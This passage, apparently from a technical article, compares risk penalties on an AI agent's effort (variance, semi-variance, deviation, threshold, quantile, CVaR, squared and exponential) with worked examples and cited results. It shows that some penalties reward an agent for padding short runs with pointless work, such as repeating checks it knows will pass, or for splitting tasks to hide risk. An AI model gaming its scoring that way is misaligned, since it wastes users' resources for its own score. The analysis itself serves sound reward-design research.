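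In another of their examples, the budget is 7 units and three tasks remain. The predictable model costs 3 units per call and solves 85% of tasks. The erratic model again solves every task, and the example gives two versions of its costs. In the first, a call costs 0.5 units with probability 0.8 and 10 otherwise. In the second, a call costs 2 units with probability 0.95 and 10 otherwise. Both versions have a mean of 2.4, and in both the level that at most 2.5% of calls exceed is 10. A penalty based on either number, or on both together, is therefore the same for the two versions. But the customer should start with the predictable model in the first version and the erratic one in the second, because a call to the erratic model ends service 20% of the time in the first and 5% in the second. Under a hard budget, the chance of exceeding it matters more than the size of the excess. A call that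 costs 900 units ends service just as a call that costs 10 does, although the customer still has to pay for it.

Qin and colleagues also build a router for the realistic case in which nobody knows these probabilities in advance. It scores each model by an optimistic estimate of its chance of solving the task, minus a weight times a cautious estimate of the call's cost. For the cautious estimate, the router learns how often answers exceed each of a few fixed lengths and uses the shortest one that it estimates answers will rarely exceed. The weight is a version of λ that rises after a call that used more than its share of the remaining budget and falls after one that used less.

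At the tightest budgets in their tests, this router solved an average of 216 problems from MATH500 and 85 questions from GPQA, another standard test, more than twice as many as the best alternative they implemented. These figures compare whole systems, so the cautious cost estimate may account for only part of the gain. Qin and colleagues also show that their pricing rule isn't ideal. With its starting settings fixed, the initial price for each unit of spending never falls as the number of waiting tasks grows. The rule can therefore switch from the erratic model to the predictable one as the queue gets longer, but it can't switch back when the queue is very long, which the best policy in the table does.

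## Variance penalties and why they can reward wasted effort

A mean penalty ignores how much runs differ, and a worst-case penalty ignores how probable each run is. A variance penalty depends on both. The agent pays for

$$\rho(C) = \mathbb{E}[C] + \kappa\,\mathrm{Var}(C)$$

where Var(C) is the variance of effort and κ is a weight that the designer chooses. If two plans have the same mean, the more erratic one gets the larger penalty.

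The formula comes from finance. In 1952, the economist Harry Markowitz proposed judging an investment portfolio by the mean and the variance of its return. A portfolio is efficient in his sense if no other offers a higher mean without a higher variance, or a lower variance without a lower mean. Investors often choose among efficient portfolios by maximising the mean minus a multiple of the variance, as Piribauer, Sankur and Baier explain in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (2022). A low mean is better for effort, so the designer adds the variance to the mean.

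The steady plan has no variance, so its penalty is 10 units whatever κ is. The mixed plan's variance is 16 and the risky plan's is about 144, nearly all of it from the rare run of 60 units. With κ at 0.1, the penalties are 10 for steady, 8 + 1.6 = 9.6 for mixed and 7.75 + 14.4 = 22.1 for risky, so the agent picks the mixed plan. It would pick the risky plan with κ below about 0.002 and the steady plan with κ above 0.125.

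These values of κ depend on the unit used to measure effort, because variance is in squared units. A designer who switches from minutes to seconds has to divide κ by 60 to keep the same ranking.

### What one more unit of effort costs

Suppose a plan takes c units of effort with probability p, and its mean over all outcomes is m. If the agent spends slightly more effort whenever that outcome occurs, the penalty changes at the rate

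$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial c} = p\,\bigl[\,1 + 2\kappa\,(c - m)\,\bigr]$$

The 1 in the brackets comes from the mean and the rest from the variance. The bracketed expression is the effective penalty for one more unit of effort in a run that has taken c units. It equals 1 when c is average and rises steadily with c.

In the retry task, the agent eventually gives up because the penalty on each further unit of effort rises as the run gets longer. Each attempt adds 2 units of expected value, so the agent stops when the penalty on the next unit of effort exceeds 2. With κ at 0.1, this marginal penalty reaches 2 in a run that is 5 units above the mean. An agent that stops after 12 attempts uses 7.2 units on average, so the marginal penalty reaches 2 at about 12.2 attempts, and an exact calculation also gives a limit of 12. The agent succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 52% under the worst-case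 penalty. As with that penalty, the designer can choose where the agent stops, here by changing κ.

### Padding

In the same formula, the bracket is negative if c is more than 1/(2κ) below the mean, and the agent can then lower its penalty by wasting effort in that low-effort run. The waste raises the mean, but it also brings the run closer to the others, and the resulting drop in variance can reduce the penalty by more than the higher mean increases it.

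Take the mixed plan with κ at 0.5. Padding now pays in any run more than 1 unit below the mean, and the 4-unit run is 4 units below it. If the agent raises that run to x units, the penalty is

$$\frac{x+12}{2} + 0.5\left(\frac{12-x}{2}\right)^2$$

which is 16 when x is 4 and falls to a minimum of 11.5 when x is 10. So the agent finishes in 4 minutes and then wastes 6 more, perhaps by repeating checks that it knows will pass. Mean effort rises from 8 units to 11, and the long run still takes 12. Nobody gains anything from this except the agent, by its own score.

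An agent that could choose among all three plans wouldn't do this. With κ at 0.5, the steady plan's penalty is 10, lower than the padded mixed plan's 11.5. Padding the mixed plan reduces its penalty only when κ is above 0.125, and at those values the steady plan's penalty is already lower. But choosing a steady plan can also waste effort. Suppose a fourth plan takes either 2 or 10 units, with equal probability. It never takes more effort than the steady plan and takes far less half the time. Its mean is 6 and its variance is 16, so if κ is above 0.25 the agent prefers the steady plan and spends 10 units every time.

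Padding can also reduce the penalty at the milder κ of 0.1. In the retry task, a success on the first attempt takes 1 unit, which is 6.2 below the mean for the agent that stops after 12. If that agent wasted one more unit after such a success, its penalty would fall, but only by about 0.015.

*Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) points out a similar problem in investing, where mean-variance efficiency doesn't always favour more money over less. One fix is to imagine the investor setting aside whatever amount gives the remainder the best score, and to give the whole portfolio that score. The equivalent for effort is to give each plan the lowest penalty it could reach by padding, without requiring the agent to pad. The mixed plan's penalty at κ = 0.5 would then be 11.5 whether or not the agent wasted any effort.

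This removes the reason to waste effort but doesn't always give the agent a reason to avoid it. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) shows that the repaired investor can be indifferent between two prospects when one of them pays more in some outcomes. The repaired agent would also be indifferent between finishing the short run in 4 units and stretching it to 10. A small extra penalty on the mean would make it prefer 4.

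### Variance in tasks with many steps

With a mean penalty, an agent can plan a long task by working backwards, because the best way to continue depends only on its present state. With a variance penalty, the best way to continue also depends on the effort already used. Piribauer and colleagues study this for an agent that collects rewards until it reaches a goal and maximises the mean of its total reward minus κ times the variance of that total.

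Their first example has a single choice among four actions. α ends the task at once with no reward. Each of the others gives a fixed reward per step and has a fixed chance of ending the task after each step. γ has a mean of 10/3 and a variance of 10/9, while δ has a slightly higher mean and a much higher variance. δ is best when κ is 1/13 or less, γ is best when κ is 1, with a score of 20/9, and α is best when κ is 3 or more. β is never best. The mean and variance of γ imply that it gives 3 per step and has a nine in ten chance of ending the task after each step. A sufficiently cautious agent therefore chooses no reward over an action that always gives at least 3.

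A second example from Piribauer and colleagues shows why the agent has to remember its running total. The agent arrives at the last decision with some reward already collected: none in half of the runs, 1 unit in a quarter, 2 in an eighth, and so on. It can then take one more unit for free or decline it. Among rules that take the unit only when the total is below some threshold, the best when κ is 1 takes it at a total of 0 or 1 and declines it at 2 or more, though the choice is the same every time. Another unit in a good run would add more to the variance penalty than to the mean.

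They prove that this pattern is general when rewards are never negative. Once the agent's total passes a certain value, which they call a saturation point, every optimal policy keeps the expected further reward as low as it can. The agent therefore needs to track its total only up to that point. But the saturation point can be enormous, and finding the best policy is hard. Deciding whether any policy can beat a given score is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in time polynomial in the size of the model. Polynomial-time methods exist for the mean alone.

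In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) warned that a decision maker with unexpectedly large early gains may seek losses later to keep the variance small. They also proved that, even with a fixed number of steps, it is NP-hard to decide whether a policy can reach a given mean without exceeding a given variance. Their proof uses the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which has no known fast general method.

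A practical way around the difficulty is to guess the mean and penalise squared distance from the guess, as Xia and Yu (2025) do in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*. Because the guess is constant, ordinary backward planning works again, as long as the agent's state includes the running total. They then replace the guess with the resulting policy's mean and repeat until nothing changes.

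The procedure may find only a local optimum, as the three plans show. Let κ be 0.12, so the mixed plan is best with a penalty of 9.92. If the first guess is 10, the steady plan scores 10 and the mixed plan scores 8 + 0.12 × 20 = 10.4. The procedure picks the steady plan and stops, because that plan's mean equals the guess. If the first guess is 8, it picks the mixed plan. In Xia and Yu's tests, the method found the global optimum for investment and queueing problems but only local optima for inventory management.

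### Alternatives that count only bad outcomes

A variance penalty penalises unexpectedly good outcomes as well as bad ones, so an obvious remedy is to count only the bad ones. Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024) tested this remedy and others in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*. They wanted policies that reduce the chance of a very low total reward but still collect as much as possible in runs that are already going well.

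Semi-variance is the average squared distance below the mean, with deviations above the mean counted as zero. Baier and colleagues found, to their surprise, that it has the same flaw. In their example, half of the runs earn nothing, and the rest earn one or more blocks of k units and then offer one extra unit. Taking the extra unit in a good run doesn't add to that run's deviation, but it raises the mean and so increases the squared shortfall of all the runs that earned nothing. If k is greater than 1/κ, the added penalty is larger than the gain, and the agent does best to decline the unit whenever it already has at least 2k. They can build such an example for any κ above zero.

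Mean absolute deviation (MAD) is the average distance from the mean, without squaring. If the penalty weight κ is at most 1/2, the agent can always switch to plain reward maximisation without loss once its total exceeds the highest achievable mean. If κ is above 1/2, switching lowers its score in some tasks. For example, if nine runs in ten earn nothing whatever the agent does, the MAD is 1.8 times the mean. At κ = 0.6 the penalty is then 1.08 times the mean, which is more than the mean itself, so the agent scores best by earning as little as possible in the tenth run.

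Counting only the downward half of the MAD changes only the scale, because deviations above and below the mean always balance. The safe limit on the weight for that version is 1. With the MAD or semi-variance, but not with variance, the best policy may have to choose at random between actions. In one example, the agent chooses between 40 units for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. With semi-variance at a weight of 0.01, the best policy is to gamble about 21% of the time.

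In the simplest alternative from Baier and colleagues, the designer replaces the mean with a fixed threshold t, and the agent loses κ for each unit by which its total falls short of t. Because t doesn't move when a good run improves, the agent never has a reason to decline further reward. The agent has to track its total only up to t, so computing time grows polynomially with the size of the model and the value of t.

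They ran both safe methods on standard models of computer protocols. They tested the threshold method on a protocol in which three to eight processes elect a leader. The largest model had about 18 million states, which grew to about 240 million once each state also recorded the running total up to a threshold of 13. Solving it took about 40 minutes. With the MAD at a weight of 0.4, models of about 200,000 states took less than 200 seconds. The experiments measured only computing time, and the paper leaves open whether the resulting policies are sensibly cautious in realistic cases.

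### From rewards to effort

These theorems are mostly about collecting rewards, while an effort penalty is about using up resources. Piribauer and colleagues note that their variance results also hold for an agent that minimises the total it accumulates. Past the saturation point, such an agent minimises the expected remaining total. When the total is effort, this is desirable because the agent finishes an already long run with as little further effort as it can, and the waste occurs in low-effort runs instead.

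Baier and colleagues caution that minimising isn't symmetric with maximising when the amounts are never negative, and they leave minimising for future work. An agent that has already collected a large reward knows that the run is a good one, but an agent that has used little effort so far may still run into trouble. It can be sure that the run took little effort only when it has nearly finished, so it would pad the run with wasted effort at that point.

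Semi-variance counts only deviations above the mean, but it can still reward padding. Adding a unit of effort to a run below the mean changes the penalty in proportion to 1 − 2κD, where D is the average excess over the mean, with runs below it counted as zero. The mixed plan has a D of 2, so padding lowers the penalty when κ is above 0.25. At a κ of 0.5, the agent would stretch the 4-unit run to 8, which lowers the penalty from 12 to 11.

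With the MAD, the marginal penalty on a unit of effort in a run below the mean is 1 − 2κP, where κ is the weight on the MAD and P is the share of runs above the mean. P is always less than 1, so the marginal penalty can't be negative if κ is at most 1/2. A more general argument gives the same limit. Needless effort that averages w units per run raises the mean by w and can lower the MAD by at most 2w, so it never lowers the total penalty if κ is at most 1/2.

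However, the safe range allows only mild caution. Even at a weight of 1/2, the effective penalty for one more unit of effort in a long run is below 2. Since each attempt at the retry task adds 2 units of value, the agent never gives up.

A threshold penalty on effort charges an extra κ for each unit above t:

$$\rho(C) = \mathbb{E}[C] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}[\max(C - t,\,0)]$$

More effort in any run raises this penalty, so padding never lowers it. The same is true of a penalty on mean squared effort, which is closely related to variance. If a colleague needs the machine back after 15 units, t can be set to 15. In the retry task, each attempt after the fifteenth then counts against the agent by 1 + κ, and the agent gives up after the fifteenth if κ is above 1. The table compares the four penalties at weights where each leads to the mixed plan.

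| Penalty | Steady | Mixed | Risky | Attempts at the retry task | When padding pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, κ = 0.1 | 10 | 9.6 | 22.1 | 12 | In runs more than 1/(2κ) below the mean |
| Semi-variance, κ = 0.1 | 10 | 8.8 | 21.4 | 15 | In runs below the mean, if κ is above 1/(2D) |
| MAD, κ = 0.4 | 10 | 9.6 | 9.8 | No limit | Never, if κ is at most 1/2 |
| Threshold at 15, κ = 2 | 10 | 8 | 12.25 | 15 | Never |

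The attempt counts assume an agent that can't pad its effort. The drawback of the threshold penalty is that the designer has to choose t. A threshold that suits ten-minute tasks would penalise almost every run of an hour-long one. Plans that always stay below t are ranked only by their mean effort. If the user has a real deadline or budget, that sets t.

### The case for variance

Designers may still have good reasons to use variance. They need only the mean and variance of each plan's predicted effort, and the penalties for independent steps add up to the penalty for the whole task. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) derives mean-variance preferences from three simple properties, including this kind of additivity and a preference for the less dispersed of two gambles with the same mean.

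A variance penalty also rises when overruns are correlated, whereas a mean penalty stays the same. A hundred runs of the risky plan have a mean total of 775 units. The variance of that total is about 14,000 if the runs go wrong independently and 1.4 million if they all go wrong together. If the designer penalises the whole batch with κ at 0.001, the penalty is about 789 in the first case and 2,212 in the second. The penalty for a hundred runs of the steady plan is 1,000, so the agent would prefer the risky plan only when failures are independent.

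Padding is also avoidable if κ is small enough. Effort can't be negative, so no run can fall below the plan's mean effort, m, by more than m itself. If κ is at most 1/(2m), adding effort to a run therefore never lowers the penalty. The agent can still be cautious under this limit. With κ at 0.05, which is safe for mean efforts up to 10 units, it picks the mixed plan and gives up on the retry task after 19 attempts, with a mean effort of 8.6 and an 86% chance of success. It has no reason to waste effort in either example. The designer must lower κ for longer tasks, though, because a value that is safe for ten-minute jobs may reward padding in hour-long ones.

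Padding is also impossible if the agent can't waste effort, for example because the software ends the run as soon as the tests pass. This is hard to guarantee, because a language-model agent can usually think for longer before it submits its answer, and an agent with a choice of plans can still pick one that always takes 10 units of effort over one that takes either 2 or 10.

A cautious designer could use variance only to break ties between plans with the same lowest mean effort. Padding a plan would raise its mean and disqualify it. This rule is also much easier to compute, since Piribauer and colleagues show that an agent can find the least variable of the mean-optimal policies in polynomial time. But the agent would never accept even a quarter of a unit more mean effort for a more predictable plan, so it would still choose the risky plan over the mixed one.

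Sometimes spread really is what matters. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of a manufacturing process that deposits material on a surface. The main aim is to deposit as much as possible, but the maker also wants the components to be similar to each other, so keeping the variance small is a sensible second aim. The contractor who must name an exact finishing time is in a similar position, and for that contractor, waiting until the stated time may be worth the effort. Most users of an AI agent are happy when it finishes early, and for them a penalty that treats an early finish as a deviation measures the wrong thing. (For some heavy-tailed tasks the variance is also infinite, even though the mean is finite.)

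## Quantiles and conditional value-at-risk

A quantile and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) both measure the high-effort end of a plan's distribution, so neither counts an early finish against the plan. Both need one setting, the fraction t of runs that the designer regards as the tail. (In the threshold penalty, t was a level of effort. Here it is a share of runs, 10% in the worked examples.)

In symbols, the quantile, or value-at-risk (VaR), is

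$$\mathrm{VaR}_t(C) = \min\{\,v : P(C > v) \le t\,\}$$

The quantile suits a promise such as "nine runs in ten will finish within 15 minutes". Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) point out in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that keeping the quantile below a limit is the same as keeping the chance of exceeding that limit to at most t. But the quantile doesn't measure how long the remaining runs take.

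CVaR is the mean effort over the worst fraction t of runs. In Meggendorfer's example of a hundred runs, the worst 40% are the fifteen that take 9 units, the five that take 8 and twenty of the twenty-five that take 7, since including all twenty-five would make the tail 45% of runs. The CVaR is the mean of these forty runs, 7.875, while the quantile is 7.

### A formula for CVaR

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that CVaR is also the answer to a small minimisation problem:

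$$\mathrm{CVaR}_t(C) = \min_v \left\{\, v + \frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(C - v,\,0)] \,\right\}$$

Suppose the agent books v units of effort in advance, paying 1 for each whether or not it uses them, and pays 1/t for each unit beyond the booking. CVaR is its average bill when it books the amount that minimises that average. With t at 10%, each unit beyond the booking costs 10. For the risky plan, the best booking is 5 units, with an average bill of 5 + 10 × 0.05 × 55 = 32.5. Booking all 60 units would cost 60, and booking nothing would cost 77.5 on average.

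The quantile is always a best booking, and if several amounts are equally good, it is the smallest of them. The designer therefore doesn't have to find the quantile first, because the agent can choose its plan and the booking v together. It can use simulated runs in place of the exact distribution, and in many problems the choice then reduces to linear programming, which has fast standard methods.

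The excess term is the same as in the threshold penalty, but here the minimisation sets the threshold, so it grows with the task.

### Tail or confidence level

The parameter's meaning varies between papers. In Meggendorfer's work, as here, t is the size of the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev use its complement, the confidence level, so a 10% tail corresponds to a level of 0.90. Sarykalin and colleagues also use the confidence level, except in one formula taken from another author, where the same letter has to mean the size of the tail.

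The difference can change the agent's choice. If a designer enters 0.1 in software that expects a confidence level, the software averages over the worst 90% of runs. The risky plan's CVaR is then about 8.1 instead of 32.5, and the agent picks that plan. If the penalty rises towards the worst case as the parameter approaches zero, the parameter is the tail fraction.

### The three plans

With t at 10%, the quantile is 10 units for the steady plan, 12 for the mixed plan and 5 for the risky plan, because only 5% of the risky plan's runs take more than 5 units. An agent with a quantile penalty therefore picks the risky plan, and would still pick it if the bad run took 6,000 units instead of 60.

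CVaR is also 10 for the steady plan and 12 for the mixed plan. In the worst tenth of the risky plan's runs, half take 60 units and half take 5, so its CVaR is 32.5 and the agent picks the steady plan. If the bad runs took 6,000 units instead of 60, the CVaR would be about 3,000.

| Penalty | Steady | Mixed | Risky | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile, t = 1% | 10 | 12 | 60 | Steady |
| Quantile, t = 10% | 10 | 12 | 5 | Risky |
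| CVaR, t = 1% | 10 | 12 | 60 | Steady |
| CVaR, t = 10% | 10 | 12 | 32.5 | Steady |
| CVaR, t = 60% | 10 | 10.7 | 9.6 | Risky |
| CVaR, t = 100% (the mean) | 10 | 8 | 7.75 | Risky |

The risky plan's quantile jumps from 5 to 60 as soon as t drops below 5%, while its CVaR climbs gradually to 60 as t falls to 5%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, prove that CVaR always changes continuously with t. They call the quantile's jumps distressing in a measure that people risk large sums on.

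Sarykalin and colleagues observe that a trader may prefer the quantile while the firm's owner may prefer CVaR, because the owner, not the trader, pays for very large losses. An agent's operator may be in the trader's position if the customer pays for overruns. But the quantile can be a legitimate choice if an enforced cap ends a run anyway, because the size of the excess may then not matter, as in Qin and colleagues' budget problem.

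### The retry task

A plan that allows at most N attempts at the retry task uses all N whenever the first N − 1 fail. This happens in 10.9% of runs when N = 22 and more often when N is smaller, so for these plans the worst tenth of runs all take exactly N attempts and CVaR equals the maximum. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that CVaR equals the maximum for any plan whose largest possible effort has a probability above t.

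For limits up to 22, the agent maximises the same expression as under a worst-case penalty, so it again commits to stop after 7 attempts. Raising the limit above 22 doesn't help, because each further attempt adds 2 units of value but 10 units to the penalty, both weighted by the probability that the run gets that far.

The two penalties differ on the plan that never gives up. Its maximum effort is infinite, but its CVaR is only 31.85. Under the CVaR penalty, the plan scores 20 − 31.85 = −11.85, which is still worse than doing nothing.

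The limit of 7 holds for every t below 50%. Above 50%, each attempt adds more value than penalty, so the agent never gives up, as when the penalty is on the mean. The designer can change the limit by changing λ. With t at 10% and λ at 0.5, the agent stops after 14 attempts.

The quantile penalty also leads to a limit of 7 when λ is 1. But when λ is 0.5, the agent continues until it succeeds, because attempts after the twenty-second don't increase the penalty. This plan has a quantile of 22, so its penalty is 11 and its score is 9, compared with 8.4 for the best plan with a limit of 22 or less.

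### Coherent risk measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called a measure with all of them coherent. For effort, they are:

- Monotonicity. If one plan never takes more effort than another, whatever happens, its penalty is no higher.
- Translation invariance. Adding a fixed amount of effort to every run raises the penalty by that amount.
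- Positive homogeneity. Doubling the effort of every run doubles the penalty.
- Subadditivity. The penalty for two tasks together is at most the sum of their separate penalties.

The mean, the worst case and CVaR are all coherent. A variance penalty isn't monotone. It isn't homogeneous either, which is why κ had to change when the designer switched from minutes to seconds.

An agent can't lower a monotone penalty by padding its plan, because padding adds effort to some runs and removes it from none. CVaR is monotone because, for any v, extra effort can only increase max(C − v, 0) or leave it unchanged, so the minimum over v that defines CVaR can't fall.

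Many papers define CVaR as the mean effort of all runs at or above the quantile. This is right if effort varies continuously, but it can fail if effort comes in whole steps. Suppose a plan takes 4 units in 50% of its runs, 5 in 45% and 60 in 5%. Its quantile at 10% is 5, and the mean of the runs at 5 or above is 10.5. If the agent pads the 4-unit runs to 5, the quantile is still 5 but every run is now at or above it, so the mean falls to 7.75 and the agent is rewarded for padding. The proper definition averages exactly the worst 10% of runs, which gives a CVaR of 32.5 in both cases.

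Parmentier and Meunier (2014), in *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Risk Measures*, use the shortcut, although their travel times are whole numbers. Their route-finding method needs a property slightly stronger than monotonicity, which they describe as penalising delay. If one route is at least as likely as another to arrive by any given time, its penalty must be no higher. A planner can then discard a partial route without working out all the ways to complete it. They note that variance lacks this property. The quantile has it, and so does CVaR when calculated properly, but the shortcut doesn't, as the padding example shows.

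The quantile is not subadditive, so the quantile of a total can exceed the sum of the separate quantiles. One run of the risky plan has a quantile of 5 at t = 10%, so a designer who penalises three runs separately counts 15 units. But the chance that at least one of three independent runs goes badly is 14%, and the quantile of their total is 70. An agent could therefore hide most of its risk by splitting a long task into short ones, each with a bad outcome too rare to affect its quantile. The CVaR of the same total is about 74, below the 97.5 obtained by adding the three separate values. If all three runs go badly together, the CVaR of the total rises to 97.5, so CVaR also responds to correlated overruns.

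### CVaR as a pessimistic mean

CVaR is also the highest mean effort that an imagined opponent could produce by shifting probability between outcomes, if it can multiply each outcome's probability by at most 1/t. With t at 10%, the opponent can raise the probability of the risky plan's bad run from 5% to 50%, which gives a mean of 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 5 = 32.5. For the mixed plan, it can make the 12-unit outcome certain.

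A CVaR penalty is therefore a very cautious form of the robust penalty on the largest plausible mean. The risky plan's CVaR is about three times the 10.5 units that the robust penalty gave it earlier. If the forecast leaves out some way for the run to go wrong, CVaR doesn't account for it at any t, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero.

*Robust Stochastic Shortest-Path Planning via Risk-Sensitive Incremental Sampling* (Enwerem, Noorani and colleagues, 2024) uses this reading to plan a robot's route around obstacles when the length of each segment is uncertain. The program builds a tree of possible routes and extends it along segments with low CVaR. In simulations, the amount of noise affected the lengths of its routes much less than it affected the lengths of the standard method's routes.

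They calculate a route's CVaR by adding up the CVaRs of its segments. CVaR is subadditive, so this sum is an upper bound, but they assume the segments are independent, which makes the bound loose on long routes. With 100 similar segments whose lengths follow independent normal distributions, the sum overstates the excess of CVaR over the mean by a factor of ten. An agent that penalised each step of a long task separately would be too cautious for the same reason.

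### Planning a whole task

Meggendorfer studies how to minimise the CVaR of the total when an agent makes many choices on the way to a goal. The setting t = 0 gives the worst case and t = 1 gives the mean, so one parameter covers the whole range between them. The central result is a formula for the total:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_t = n + \frac{E_n}{t}$$

Here n is the quantile and E_n is the expected effort remaining after n units, averaged over all runs, with finished runs counted as zero. In the retry task, 9.85% of runs are unfinished after 22 attempts and need 10 more on average. E_n is therefore 0.985, and CVaR is 22 + 0.985/0.1 = 31.85.

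The formula separates the aim of finishing most runs quickly from the aim of leaving the rest in states close to the goal. These aims can conflict. In Meggendorfer's example, one action has both the lower mean and the lower quantile, but another has the lower CVaR. The first action would still have the lower quantile however long its tail became.

Once a run has used n units, the best policy is risk-neutral. Every run that gets this far is in the tail, and CVaR is a plain average over the tail, so the agent should minimise its expected remaining effort. Suppose such an agent had one more job to do and could choose among the three plans. It would pick the risky plan, with its mean of 7.75, even though a bad outcome would add 60 units to what is already one of its longest runs. A CVaR penalty discourages the agent from entering the tail, but inside the tail it is no more cautious than a mean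 penalty. (An agent that applied the 10% rule afresh at that point would choose the steady plan, so its choices can reverse when it re-plans.)

Before the quantile, the best action may depend on the exact amount of effort used so far. In one of Meggendorfer's examples, runs circulate in a loop and leave it in batches for a last choice between a safe action and a riskier one with a slightly lower mean. The choice doesn't matter for a batch that leaves early, because it will finish before the quantile either way. The riskier action is better for a batch that leaves late, because the batch is entirely in the tail and the action's mean is lower. The safe action can be best for a batch in between, which lies partly in the tail. The agent has to recognise that batch, and the number of steps before it can grow exponentially with the number of states, so the policy may need exponential memory.

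Meggendorfer gives two exact algorithms, both exponential in the worst case. The first solves a linear program for each guessed quantile to find the best policy with that quantile. The second is a form of value iteration over increasing effort limits n. For each state, it calculates the best trade-off between the chance of finishing within n and the expected effort that remains afterwards. Both can stop when the guess or limit exceeds the best CVaR found so far, because a quantile is never larger than the corresponding CVaR.

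In tests at t = 10%, value iteration was much faster than the linear programs. One model had a robot crossing a grid to its charger while a janitor wandered in the way. On the largest version, with 12,796 states, the linear programs took more than an hour, value iteration took 221 seconds, and minimising the mean took 15 seconds. On a model of a wireless network protocol with 87,345 states, the linear programs ran out of memory, while value iteration took about a second, as did minimising the mean.

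The lowest mean in the wireless model was 48.0 steps and the lowest CVaR was 62.3. Meggendorfer doesn't report the CVaR of the policy with the lowest mean, so these tests don't show how far the method shortens the long runs. Behaviour did change in another test, where an agent moving along a line could take single steps or gamble on doubling its position, with a 10% chance of losing half its progress. As t became smaller, the best policy stopped gambling at certain points, and the quantile rose sharply each time. This made ordinary runs slower but shortened the tail.

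### What the choice of t decides

The choice of t in CVaR can seem arbitrary, and the usual tails in finance (10%, 5% and 1%) are round numbers that nobody has derived from anything. The booking formula suggests one way to choose t. If unplanned effort costs five times as much as planned effort, perhaps because the operator has to rent extra machines at short notice, t should be 20%. The second reading suggests another way, which is to set 1/t to the factor by which the designer fears the forecast understates the chance of a bad run.

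In the worked examples, the exact value of t hardly matters, because the agent picks the steady plan at any t below 55% and the risky plan at any t above it. Another weakness is that no value of t makes the agent pick the mixed plan, which many users would prefer.

This is because CVaR doesn't depend on anything below the quantile. At t = 10%, the mixed plan's penalty is 12, the same as for a plan that always takes 12 units, so the agent neither gains nor loses by padding the 4-unit run. For the same reason, it is indifferent between the steady plan and the earlier plan that takes either 2 or 10 units.

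Sarykalin and colleagues recommend mixing CVaRs with different tails, partly because a single small tail gives too much weight to the part of the distribution that is hardest to estimate. The mean is CVaR with a tail of 100%, so the simplest mixture is

$$\rho(C) = (1 - w)\,\mathbb{E}[C] + w\,\mathrm{CVaR}_t(C)$$

where w is between 0 and 1. The mixture is still coherent, and if w is below 1, extra effort in any run that can happen raises the penalty. With t at 10% and w at 0.25, the penalties are 10 for the steady plan, 9 for the mixed plan and 13.9 for the risky plan. The agent picks the mixed plan at any w between about 0.012 and 0.5, a wide enough range that the designer doesn't need to set w precisely.

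The mixture is also less severe on the retry task. With w at 0.25, the agent commits to 16 attempts instead of 7 and succeeds 81% of the time instead of 52%. In terms of the imagined opponent, it can now multiply a probability by at most 3.25, and it can't reduce any probability by more than a quarter. (Mixing doesn't help with tasks so heavy-tailed that the mean is infinite, because CVaR is then infinite too.)

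## Squared and exponential penalties

Squared and exponential penalties are simple ways to model the sixtieth unit of effort as more harmful than the fifth. A run that takes effort C incurs a penalty φ(C), where φ rises faster than C. The agent minimises the average penalty, so it still maximises an expectation, but it is now risk-averse about effort.

*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) explains this with Jensen's inequality. If φ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, the penalty on the average effort is never more than the average penalty. Under a squared penalty, a plan that always takes 8 units is penalised 64. The mixed plan also averages 8 units, but its penalty is either 16 or 144, which averages 80.

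### Squared effort

The expected square of effort is the squared mean plus the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[C^2] = \mathbb{E}[C]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(C)$$

The mixed plan's penalty of 80 is therefore 64 + 16. The steady plan's penalty is 100 and the risky plan's is 203.75, of which 180 comes from the rare 60-unit run. The agent therefore picks the mixed plan.

This penalty includes the variance, but an agent can never reduce the penalty by padding a run, because squared effort always rises with effort. Wasting effort in a short run may lower the variance, but it raises the squared mean by more.

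Unlike with a variance penalty, the ranking of the three plans doesn't depend on the unit, because switching from minutes to seconds multiplies all three penalties by 3,600. In this example, the agent picks the mixed plan for any power of effort between about 1.1 and 3.7, the risky plan below that range and the steady plan above it.

The squared charge also makes the agent give up on the retry task. Suppose the designer replaces λC with 0.05C². This is lower than the old charge (with λ at 1) for runs under 20 units and higher for longer ones. After n failures, one more attempt raises the charge by

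$$0.05\left[(n+1)^2 - n^2\right] = 0.05\,(2n+1)$$

and it still adds 2 units of expected value. The twentieth attempt costs 1.95 and the twenty-first would cost 2.05, so the agent stops after 20 attempts, with an 88% chance of success. A linear charge can't produce such a stop.

The designer can move the stopping point by changing the coefficient. With 0.025 instead of 0.05, the agent makes up to 40 attempts. But it has to count the attempts it has already made. If it restarted the count from zero after every failure, the penalty for the next attempt would always be 0.05 and it would never give up.

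The squared penalty is also easy to use in training, because the designer only has to subtract 0.05C² instead of λC from the reward after each run.

### The exponential penalty

The exponential penalty is

$$\rho(C) = \frac{1}{\theta}\,\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta C}\right]$$

where θ is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent avoids risk. The agent's charge for a run is exp(θC), and the logarithm converts the average charge back into units of effort. The result is the fixed effort that the agent considers as bad as the uncertain one. *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2023), a set of course notes, calls it the effective cost. For small θ it is close to

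$$\mathbb{E}[C] + \frac{\theta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(C)$$

which is a variance penalty with κ equal to θ/2. As θ grows, the penalty approaches the largest possible effort. It never rewards padding, for the same reason as the squared charge.

| Penalty | Steady | Mixed | Risky | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared effort | 100 | 80 | 203.75 | Mixed |
| Exponential, θ = 0.01 | 10 | 8.1 | 8.6 | Mixed |
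| Exponential, θ = 0.1 | 10 | 8.8 | 30.8 | Mixed |
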